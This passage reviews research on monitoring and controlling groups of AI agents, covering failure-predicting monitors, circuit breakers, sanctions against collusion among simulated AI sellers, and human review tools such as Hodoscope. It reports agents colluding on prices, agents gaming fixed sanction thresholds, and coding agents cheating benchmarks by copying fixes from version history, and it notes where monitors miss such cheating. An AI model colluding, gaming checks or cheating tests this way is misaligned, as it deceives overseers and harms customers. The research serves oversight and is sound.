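In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested a monitor that predicts when a group of agents is about to fail and then resets part of its work. They call an agent "rogue" if it causes the group to fail, though the agents in their experiments were mostly confused rather than disobedient.

The monitor doesn't interpret the messages. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and the monitor examines these probabilities at the points where an agent names its choice, such as a suspect in a detective game. One measure is entropy:

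entropy = − sum over the options of (probability × log₂ of the probability)

If one suspect has a probability of 95 percent and five others have 1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.4. If five suspects have 20 percent each, it is about 2.3, which means the agent is close to guessing. The monitor also uses the number of turns so far and two other statistics that describe the shape of the distribution. A simple classifier, trained on games with known results, uses all of these to estimate the probability that the group will succeed. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor triggers a reset.

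In the detective game, WhoDunitEnv, agents share clues to identify a culprit, and any accusation ends the game. In the asymmetric version, one agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what the suspects look like. In the symmetric version, every agent can see the suspects and has a few facts about the culprit. A reset starts the whole game over.

The other environment, GovSim, is a simulated fishery that collapses if the agents catch too much. A reset can't return caught fish, so it only deletes the agents' latest discussion and has them hold it again without knowing about the first one.

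| Environment | Model | Result of adding the monitor and resets |
|---|---|---|
| WhoDunitEnv, asymmetric | GPT-4o | Success rate up 6.1 points |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | Up 10.6 points |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | Up 10.3 points |
| WhoDunitEnv, symmetric | GPT-4o | Up 4.1 points |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | Up 7.0 points |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | Up 4.5 points |
| GovSim | Qwen 1.5 110B | Fishery survived in 55% of games, up from 35% |
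| | GPT-4o | Survival stayed at 100%; efficiency rose from 69.1% to 76.0% |

The largest gain in WhoDunitEnv, 17.4 points, came from Llama with 14 suspects and two resets. The GovSim results are less certain because they cover only 20 games. The fishery survived in 11 games instead of 7, and the margin of error on each percentage is about 20 points.

The timing of a reset seems to matter, beyond the extra attempt it gives the group. With Qwen in the asymmetric game, one reset raised success from 59.8 to 70.1 percent, while the best alternative method reached 62.5 percent and took slightly more turns. The extent of the reset also seems to matter. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alert gave 56.6 percent success, no better than doing nothing, perhaps because the error remained in the shared conversation.

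Barbi and colleagues also examined 50 moments when the monitor had triggered. In 48 percent of them, an agent had shared false information. In another 28 percent, an agent was repeating questions, had lost track of its role or had forgotten something important. The researchers found no visible fault in the remaining 24 percent. These possible false alarms did little harm because the agents could play again. The main drawback was that allowing one reset made games 1.4 to 1.6 times as long on average.

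The method would be less useful in the charger market because a reset can't undo a sale, and a seller's agent may fix prices without showing any uncertainty. The monitor also needs to be trained on both past successes and past failures. Two weaker models almost always failed at GovSim, so Barbi and colleagues could not train a monitor for them.

### Guiding agents as they work

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, an anonymous paper under review for a 2026 conference, presents SupervisorAgent, a language model that can intervene without restarting anything. A filter with fixed rules decides when to call it, and the reason for the call limits what it may do:

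- After an explicit error, such as a failed tool call, it can correct the result that the agent sees, add a hint or have another agent verify the facts.
- If an agent repeats itself or works inefficiently, it can add a hint or approve the behaviour, since repetition is sometimes the best way forward.
- If a tool returns an excessively long result, such as the raw code of a web page, it can replace this with a cleaned version.

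In one case, an agent was paging through a blog when SupervisorAgent told it to use a search tool instead. The supervised run took 43 percent fewer steps and used over 70 percent fewer tokens than the unsupervised one.

The main test used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, with three levels of difficulty. At Level 2, SupervisorAgent reduced the average number of tokens per task by 35 percent, from about 620,000 to 405,000, and the variance by 63 percent. Accuracy fell from 53.5 to 51.2 percent. Across all three levels, accuracy stayed at 50.9 percent and token use fell by 30 percent. These savings account for SupervisorAgent's own tokens, which averaged about 15 percent of the total. SupervisorAgent added less than a minute and a half to each task.

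Cleaning up long results produced about half of the savings. However, *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* reports that cleanup can reduce performance when it removes details that help an agent decide where to look next, such as the structure of a web page or a note that some text is missing.

This study and that of Barbi and colleagues measure task performance and cost, but not whether people oversee a group of agents better with these tools. SupervisorAgent might make later review harder because it changes what the monitored agent sees. A reviewer would need both the original result and the cleaned one to judge whether the agent or its supervisor made a mistake.

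### When intervening makes things worse

A monitor can predict failures accurately and still reduce a system's success rate. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) attributes this to disruption, which happens when an intervention derails an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. The balance can be written as

change in success rate = f × TPR × r − (1 − f) × FPR × d

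where f is the share of runs that would fail without help, r is the share of flagged failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of wrongly flagged runs that it ruins. Suppose 30 percent of runs would fail, the monitor flags 90 percent of these, and intervening rescues a fifth of them. This gains 5.4 points. If the monitor also flags 10 percent of the good runs and intervening ruins 60 percent of those, it loses 4.2 points, so the net gain is 1.2. For an agent that is easier to derail, with d at 90 percent, the same monitor would do more harm than good.

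Better prediction can't raise the gain above f × r, which is 6 points in this example. The paper found that even perfect prediction would gain at most 4 to 8 points, and that the same monitor could slightly help one model and badly harm another. Where disruption is the larger effect, the paper recommends letting the agent finish and then selecting among the results. That is sensible for drafts and calculations, but not for payments or price changes, which take effect before anyone can choose between them.

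### Quarantines and circuit breakers

Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have already used its output. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives an example with 17 agents in which the failure of one blocks six others, some of them several links away. A false alert about the first agent would therefore stop seven agents unnecessarily. The paper labels agents that depend directly on the failed one "triggered" and those further down the chain "quarantined", which gives staff an order in which to check them.

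*Airlock* (2026) tries to keep this group as small as possible. While the agents work, it records which agent has used which output. After an alert, it freezes the branches that depend on the faulty output and lets the rest continue. Cancelling only the source would leave those branches running, and halting everything would waste unaffected work. The evaluation covered 1,832 runs on a testbed, 161 smart-home runs with language models and 24,266 simulation records. On the main testbed and in the smart homes, Airlock blocked every faulty action after the alert. This result doesn't cover damage done before the alert or whether the alert was right.

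In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that could slow or stop a whole market of agents. A sudden rise in transactions or one group's unusual control over a resource could trigger them. A breaker might first raise transaction fees or limit how often the fastest agents can act, and at the extreme it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full trading would resume only after someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

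A breaker can be useful even before anyone understands the problem, because it gives people time to investigate. But the pause has drawbacks too, and deciding what counts as "non-essential" is hard during an emergency. In the charger market, the company would have to decide in advance whether a shop may still fill an order that a customer has paid for.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

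People have long experience of preventing companies from fixing prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI agents.

| Human measure | Version for AI agents | Evidence with artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, loss of tools, suspension | Tested in simulated markets |
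| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report | A proposed rule for pricing algorithms |
| Monitoring and auditing | Full logs, oversight agents, random audits | Detectors tested, with mixed results |
| Market design | Less information about rivals, a mix of models | Conflicting results on mixing models |
| Governance | Separate overseers, staged rollout, human-operated shutdown | Proposals |

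Idowu and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily conceptual and ran no experiments. One test they cite, by Chica and colleagues, penalised simple learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. Such a penalty would discourage seller A from raising its price first. But once the other four had matched the rise, none of the five would be above the average, so none would pay the penalty. A shop with unusually high costs, meanwhile, would pay it without having colluded.

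Leniency programmes are meant to make colluders distrust one another. In a design by Banerjee, the market would guarantee the revenue of the first seller that cut its price if the others then tried to punish that seller. In theory, this promise would break up the cartel without the market having to pay. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect rewards.

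Sanctions also depend on knowing whom to punish. If the company suspends B's agent, the shop can change it slightly and enter the copy under a new name. Holding the shop responsible would partly solve this, provided the company can tell which shop runs which agent. Idowu and colleagues recommend responding more strongly as the evidence gets stronger, starting with closer scrutiny after a weak flag, then restricting communication, and finally imposing sanctions.

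### Testing fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested escalating sanctions on language-model agents. The agents acted as two firms in a Cournot market, where they repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. Firms can collude without communicating by each taking over one product. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms used either the same model or different ones.

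The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the agents' prompts banned collusion, and one with enforced rules. They set out these rules in a "governance graph", a public file that lists each status a firm can have and the permitted changes between statuses. A firm could move from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars.

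A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs of collusion, and another program applied the sanctions. The researchers chose the rules, so the experiment tested enforcement rather than an AI planner. Each condition had 90 runs.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
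| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect overall, and when both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the mean level of collusion was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). This is strong evidence that enforcement works better than a written ban in this market.

The result is weaker evidence that the firms stopped colluding in every sense, because the program punished firms for market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two quantities. A firm that colluded in another way could avoid the fines and still score well on those measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

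Enforcement was also heavy, with 303 warnings, 427 fines, and at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. Suspensions were rare, partly because the rules blocked 244 requests for one when the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Requiring more evidence for harsher sanctions is a sensible safeguard, but these totals don't show how many fines were deserved.

The paper gives a condition for deterring a firm that cares only about profit:

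p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the probability of a sanction and S is its cost to the firm. If price fixing earns a charger seller 200 dollars a week and the market catches half of such cases each week, the sanction must cost at least 400 dollars. If the market catches only a tenth, the sanction must cost at least 2,000 dollars. Harsher fines can compensate for weak detection, but they also increase the losses of honest sellers who are sanctioned by mistake. With a weekly false-positive rate of 5 percent in both cases, an honest seller would lose an average of 20 dollars a week under the 400-dollar sanction and 100 dollars a week under the 2,000-dollar sanction.

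The experiment also bears on whether mixing models prevents collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable benefit from pairing models made by different companies. The two markets differ, so both results may be right, but a market operator shouldn't rely on variety alone to prevent collusion.

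### When an AI system proposes the rules

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as a planner to set tax rates for 100 simulated workers. Each worker was also a language model, with a skill level and a personal description based on US census data, and chose how many hours to work. The planner received data on workers' incomes and welfare, and once per "tax year" it could change each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points. The simulation divided the revenue equally among everyone. The planner's goal was to maximize total welfare, with more weight on people with low incomes.

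The planner's tax schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the first baseline, the actual US schedule for 2024. A schedule based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal tax rates raised it by 114 percent. The researchers found the Saez schedule by searching around the planner's own solution. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three tax rates, although according to the abstract, the planner improves on Saez solutions.

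Coming this close is still impressive for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that learned only from the results in its prompt. But the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for a real economy. Each worker's welfare included a large penalty if the model playing that worker generated a complaint about its taxes, so some of the gain may come from reducing this simulated dissatisfaction.

Another experiment let the workers elect the planner. Although nobody had programmed them to, two workers in a group of three repeatedly put each other in charge, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. An AI planner can therefore serve its stated goal, or its voters, and still treat a minority badly.

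Other simulations give language models a larger role in lawmaking. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model reviews cases that simulated agents bring, then creates, changes or removes laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a GovSim fishery write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents, move resources between them or exile one from the group. Before the vote, a sandbox checks whether each program is valid and runs, but not whether the rule is fair.

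Results like these may not carry over to other settings. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that the market studies, including the one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, often use only two agents and fixed ways of interacting. According to *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of exchange can change the outcome even when the agents and payoffs stay the same. A fine that works when firms choose quantities might fail when they choose prices, as the charger sellers do.

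When simulated agents stand for people, researchers need to compare them with real behaviour, and *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) observes that most such simulators lack this comparison. Simulating a market of AI agents is easier in one respect, because the company running the market could test the same models that the shops use, if it could also get the models' instructions.

### Checking a recommendation before using it

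Suppose the oversight agent recommends limiting price rises to 5 percent a day for every product in the market. The company could first test this limit in a simulation. The simulation should include both colluding sellers and honest sellers whose costs suddenly rise, because a simulation with only colluders can't show how the limit affects anyone else.

The way Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose their sanctions is a useful example. They tried a few sets of rules in a small number of runs, repeated the best ones with another family of models, and varied the main features to see which mattered. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the final comparison. Without new runs, a set of rules that did well by chance in the early tests would look better than it was.

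The company could then try the limit on a few products. It should choose whole products at random, not individual sellers. If the limit applied only to seller A, the other four would react to A's prices, and the company couldn't tell how they would have behaved without the limit.

The trial also has to last long enough for the agents to adjust. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. The planner reached 65 percent of the best welfare when it changed taxes every 16 steps and 90 percent when it changed them every 128, although the runs with more frequent changes were also shorter overall. A one-day trial would mostly measure the charger sellers' first reaction.

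Before the trial starts, the company should write down what would make it withdraw the limit. For example, the limit could end after 14 days unless prices had fallen by at least 3 percent compared with similar products, and end immediately if more than one shop in twenty had to sell at a loss. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

An emergency leaves no time for a trial, but the response can still be set to expire. The company could let the oversight agent freeze charger prices for 24 hours and require a person to approve any extension. If the alert was false and nobody reviewed it, five honest shops would be unable to change their prices for one day.

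## How human reviewers use the reports, and whether the reports help

If the oversight agent freezes charger prices for 24 hours, someone at the market company has one day to decide whether to extend the freeze. That person has other alerts to handle and is unlikely to read all five sellers' transcripts. The report helps if it leads to a better decision, or an equally good one in less time.

### From the queue to a decision

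Suppose a reviewer at the market company has 40 alerts and time to check only 15 of them properly. The reviewer starts with triage, deciding which alerts to check and in what order. As with the decision to raise an alert, this depends on both the probability of harm and its size. A 10 percent chance of price fixing that would cost customers 5,000 dollars should come before a 60 percent chance of a misleading product description that would cost them 200 dollars.

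In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend the same principle for monitoring as a whole. In their example, an agent that runs compliance checks on a loan application needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meeting notes. They say companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets instead.

The reviewer next reads the explanation, mainly to find out where to look. They then check the record by opening the quoted passages, reading the text around them and, for the five sellers, looking up the wholesale price.

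Reviewing the record of an agent's work can reveal errors even when the result looks right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

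A reviewer who receives an alert can dismiss it, ask for more information, act on it or pass it to someone else. Passi and Singh argue that a reviewer can intervene well only with enough knowledge of the system, a clear enough view of its actions and enough control over it. In the products they have observed, developers focus on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

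Finally, the reviewer records whether the alert was real and why. The operator can use these verdicts to change the monitor's threshold or add examples to its instructions. Reviewers also need to check some cases that the monitor didn't flag, because problems it missed won't be among the flagged cases.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Real reviewers don't always follow these steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

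The developers described four forms of oversight:

- In a priori control, the developer sets limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing files it must never delete.
- In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out a plan together, often by dividing the job into small parts.
- In real-time monitoring, the developer watches the agent's actions or reasoning and can stop it.
- In post hoc review, the developer checks the finished work and corrects it or asks the agent to do so.

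These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after an agent's run. Still, the developers put a lot of their effort into the first two forms, which happen before an oversight agent has any behaviour to report.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards. When developers noticed trouble during a run, they usually relied on a crude sign, such as an agent taking unusually long. One said that redirecting an agent partway through didn't get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, change the prompt and start again.

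Developers discussed post hoc review more than any other form of oversight, and they found it difficult. There was a lot of code to review, and they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. Each correction also created more work, because the agent might have changed something else at the same time. One developer read and approved every line in serious projects, while others let agents work almost freely on prototypes.

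To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. The last column of the table gives a way in which each can fail.

| What the developer checks | What the developer assumes | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent followed the plan | The agent departs from it while working |
| The test results | Code that passes the tests is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
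| A quick look at the changes and the agent's reasons | Serious problems will stand out | A serious error looks like ordinary work |
| Very little, because the subject is unfamiliar | The agent knows what it is doing | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident in the answer when the agents agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models can make the same mistake.

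Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time, not as laziness. That seems fair, but whether a shortcut is good enough depends on how often it fails, which interviews can't measure. The participants were also experienced users who mostly supervised small coding tasks, not people responsible for groups of agents.

Reviewers could easily take the same shortcuts with an oversight agent's output. A reviewer who reads a strategy report instead of the transcript assumes that the report matches what the agents did, just as some developers assume that an agent followed its plan.

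### Overload, automation bias and consent fatigue

Srikumar and Nguyen use computer security as a warning about too many alerts. Security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a figure that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Burnout has many causes, and the figure doesn't measure how much worse the analysts' decisions become. Still, it suggests that simply adding more alerts would be a poor way to improve oversight.

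More staff may not solve the problem either, because many alerts require specialist knowledge as well as skill at sorting alerts. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a monitor flags a decision by a bank's agent that handles applications from new clients, and the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

Reviewers have more to read when agents work in groups. Passi and Singh cite an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the 2025 paper by Epperson and colleagues that introduced the debugging tool AGDebugger. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

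A short report reduces that load, but it can also increase automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of this bias among developers working in unfamiliar fields. One said that when an agent used a library they didn't know, they usually had to trust it. A reviewer who relies on a report because the transcript is too long or too technical is in a similar position.

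Better agents can make the bias worse. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that usually works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A reviewer who approves every request unread is right 99.5 percent of the time and may not learn for weeks that anything is wrong, especially if the harm appears much later.

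People who receive too many requests for permission may start approving them automatically, a closely related problem called consent fatigue. Spending 30 seconds on each of those 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's assurance that users of its ChatGPT agent are "always in control" because the agent asks before it takes consequential actions. They reply that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

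Passi and Singh make a convincing argument about how oversight can fail, but they don't measure how often people approve requests without reading them. Passi also co-wrote the developer study, so the two works are not independent evidence.

An operator could measure how often reviewers wrongly approve requests by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous. If reviewers approved 6 of 20 such requests, they would probably miss a substantial share of real ones too. The operator could then ask for approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Passi and Singh also suggest letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. This would make checking quicker, although the displayed reasoning might not be what the agent actually relied on.

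Some checks are quick because an expert knows what correct work should look like. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to classify the leg movements of flies. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the plot could still look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages number items from zero and others from one.

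### Directing attention with Hodoscope

Reviewers can also miss misbehaviour because nobody has told the monitor to look for it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known bugs in software. Some agents searched the project's version history, found the official fix and copied it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing this form of cheating.

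The tool Hodoscope looks for behaviour that is much more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups could be different models on one test, or one model on different tests. A person then decides what the behaviour means, including whether it is bad.

1. Hodoscope divides each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model writes a two-line summary of what the agent did and why. It leaves out names that are specific to the project, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
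3. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and a further program uses these to place the actions on a flat map. Similar actions appear close together.
4. For each group, Hodoscope calculates how densely its actions cover every part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

difference for group g = density of g at this point − mean density of the other groups at this point

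Suppose one group has a density of 0.08 at some point and the other two have 0.01 and 0.03. The first group's density is 0.06 above their average, so Hodoscope colours the area red. The reviewer can click on a few actions there to read the originals.

Hodoscope can also produce a list of actions to read in order. Each action's score is a weight based on this difference, multiplied by the action's distance from the nearest one already on the list. Without the distance factor, the reviewer might read twenty nearly identical actions from the reddest area before seeing anything else.

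Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three tests of coding agents. On Commit0, where agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the researchers found that the original code was still in the project's history. The test's maintainers fixed this and recalculated the scores. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models each lost about 12 points. The researchers also used Hodoscope to find known forms of cheating on SWE-bench and on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating. Each discovery took less than ten minutes of reading.

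They then measured how many actions someone would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour.

| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

Zhong and colleagues report that Hodoscope reduces review effort by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reviewing actions in random order. On Commit0, the factor of 6 means reading five fewer actions. The saving on ImpossibleBench is far more useful, and the table shows that it depends mainly on comparing groups.

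A program with fixed rules, not a human reviewer, decided which actions counted as misbehaviour, so the figures apply to human reviewers only if they would recognise the first case on sight. The researchers also counted positions only within the group they knew contained the misbehaviour. Someone who didn't know which model was cheating would have to read the list for each model. Finding the first case quickly doesn't mean that a reviewer would find every case or could estimate how many there are.

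Like the scan statistic, Hodoscope finds nothing unusual when every agent behaves the same way. The market company could compare the five charger sellers with sellers of another product, but it might find differences unrelated to price fixing. A very rare action may not form a visible cluster. So far, Zhong and colleagues have used Hodoscope to compare separate runs, not to examine agents that interact.

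They also tested the last step of a reviewer's work, feeding the findings back to a monitor. They chose six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had found on ImpossibleBench, explained why each was cheating, and added them to the instructions of four language-model monitors.

| Monitor | AUROC before | AUROC after | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% → 0% |
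| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% → 44% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% → 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% → 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker monitors but made the best one much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples led the best monitor to concentrate on particular forms of cheating and rely less on its broader judgement. An operator should therefore retest a monitor after adding reviewers' findings, even if every finding is correct.

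### What an explanation is worth

A reviewer can find an explanation clear and still make the same decision as before. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a defined task. If bad decisions have costs, this becomes

value of an explanation = expected cost of decisions without it − expected cost of decisions with it

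Suppose an oversight agent flags a monitored agent, and the flag has a 0.165 probability of being correct, roughly the precision of the monitor in the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts. The reviewer can stop the agent or let it continue. Letting a misbehaving agent continue does 10 units of harm, and stopping a harmless one does 1.

With no other information, the expected loss is 0.835 × 1 = 0.835 from stopping the agent and 0.165 × 10 = 1.65 from letting it continue. The reviewer should stop the agent every time, since 0.165 is above the threshold of 1/11 (about 0.09) given by the earlier rule for acting on an alert.

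Now suppose the oversight agent adds an explanation. Explanation A splits the flags in half. It points to real misbehaviour in one half, where the probability rises to 0.30, and to an innocent cause in the other, where the probability falls to 0.03. Explanation B also splits the flags in half, but the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.13.

| Information | Probability that the flag is real | Best decision | Expected cost |
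|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 0.165 | Stop | 0.835 |
| Explanation A, half of the flags | 0.30 | Stop | 0.70 |
| Explanation A, the other half | 0.03 | Continue | 0.30 |
| Explanation B, half of the flags | 0.20 | Stop | 0.80 |
| Explanation B, the other half | 0.13 | Stop | 0.87 |

Explanation A reduces the average loss from 0.835 to 0.50, so it is worth 0.335 per flag. Explanation B contains information, but it is worth nothing because the reviewer should stop the agent in either case, which leaves the average loss at 0.835.

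How much an explanation helps also depends on the decision. If a miss meant a loss of 5 units instead of 10, the reviewer would stop an agent only when the probability was above about 0.17. Without an explanation, the reviewer would do slightly better to let every flagged agent continue, with an expected loss of 0.825. With explanation B, the reviewer would stop the agents at 0.20 and let those at 0.13 continue, for an average loss of 0.725. The explanation would now reduce the expected loss by 0.10 per flag.

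The value also limits how long an explanation should take to read. If one unit is 50 dollars, explanation A saves about 17 dollars per flag, so it isn't worth reading if it takes more than about 17 dollars' worth of the reviewer's time. An explanation that always revealed whether the flag was real would save at most 0.835 units, or about 42 dollars.

These figures assume that the reviewer knows how far to trust each explanation. Suppose instead that an oversight agent gives an innocent explanation for a random half of the flagged agents, and the reviewer believes it. The probability of misbehavior in that half is still 0.165, so letting those agents continue costs 1.65 on average. The overall average cost rises from 0.835 to about 1.24, so a convincing explanation that contains no information is worse than no explanation.

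Guo and colleagues distinguish this actual effect on people from what an explanation could achieve in ideal conditions. They first ask how much better a perfectly rational reader would do by using everything in the record than by always making the same decision. If the improvement is small, no explanation can help much. They then ask how much of that improvement people already achieve unaided. If the charger reviewer always looks up the wholesale price, an explanation that mentions it adds nothing. Finally, they measure how real people's decisions change when they receive the explanation.

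A perfectly rational reader who has the full record and the model's prediction provably gains nothing from an explanation calculated from these alone, because they would already have worked out everything in it. Such explanations help people because people have limited time and attention, and overlook things. The proof doesn't cover explanations that add new evidence, such as the result of a simulated replay.

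### What happened when people received explanations

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments in which an AI system assisted participants. Participants in Lai and Tan's experiment judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and those in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021) judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The table shows how much the explanations changed accuracy, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

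| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words that influenced the AI, highlighted | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random words, highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The two tasks differed greatly in how much help people needed. Without explanations, participants were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their judgements contained only about a fifth of the useful information that a rational reader could have extracted. On the product reviews, the explanations added almost nothing to what participants could work out themselves. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment began.

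The most instructive result for oversight came from the random highlights, which contained no information about which words had influenced the AI. Accuracy still rose by 7 points with them, and the interval overlaps with the one for real highlights. Perhaps the colours made people read more carefully. If an experiment compared only real explanations with none, researchers could easily credit an oversight agent's reasoning with a benefit that came from something else. A study of strategy reports therefore needs a group that receives dummy reports.

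Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the quality of people's decisions. Explanations can still help, as they did with the hotel reviews, but an operator shouldn't assume that a strategy report will improve decisions just because it sounds useful.

A third demonstration is closer to AI oversight. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human reviewer and had to tell the two apart from a text and a list of features, which are patterns that an analysis tool had found in the model's activations. Three features contained nearly all the useful information. Accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and by 4 points with five, far below what was possible. Since no human made the decisions, the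 result shows only that one model made poor use of the explanations.

These tasks also differ from reviewing agent transcripts. A hotel review takes a minute to read and has one correct label, while a multi-agent transcript may take hours, and reviewers may disagree about whether anything went wrong. An explanation can help more when the transcript is long, but a wrong explanation is also harder to catch.

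### Tests with groups of agents

Debugging tools for multi-agent systems combine several kinds of help in one interface. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 people who worked with such systems, including developers, researchers and two experts in other fields. The interviewees complained that agents kept going after something had clearly gone wrong, and said they couldn't tell which agent was responsible for a success or failure. One sometimes waited ten minutes for a whole run to finish to check a single correction.

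Wang and colleagues built XAGEN, a tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. A language model scores each task's result against a stated goal, and XAGEN displays the score and the model's reasons. Users can add comments, which the model then takes into account, and can edit the agents' instructions before trying again.

Wang and colleagues tested XAGEN with eight employees of their own organisation. Each participant tried to improve two teams of agents, one that had produced a badly designed web page and one that wrote a summary of academic research. The researchers had deliberately set up both teams to perform poorly. Each participant used XAGEN for one team and ordinary logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, for the other. The researchers varied the order to keep practice from favouring either tool.

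Participants rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best. Several said the judge helped them find the agent responsible, and some copied its reasons directly into the agents' new instructions. One found the judge's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Participants may have copied and praised the feedback because it was good, but automation bias would produce the same behaviour.

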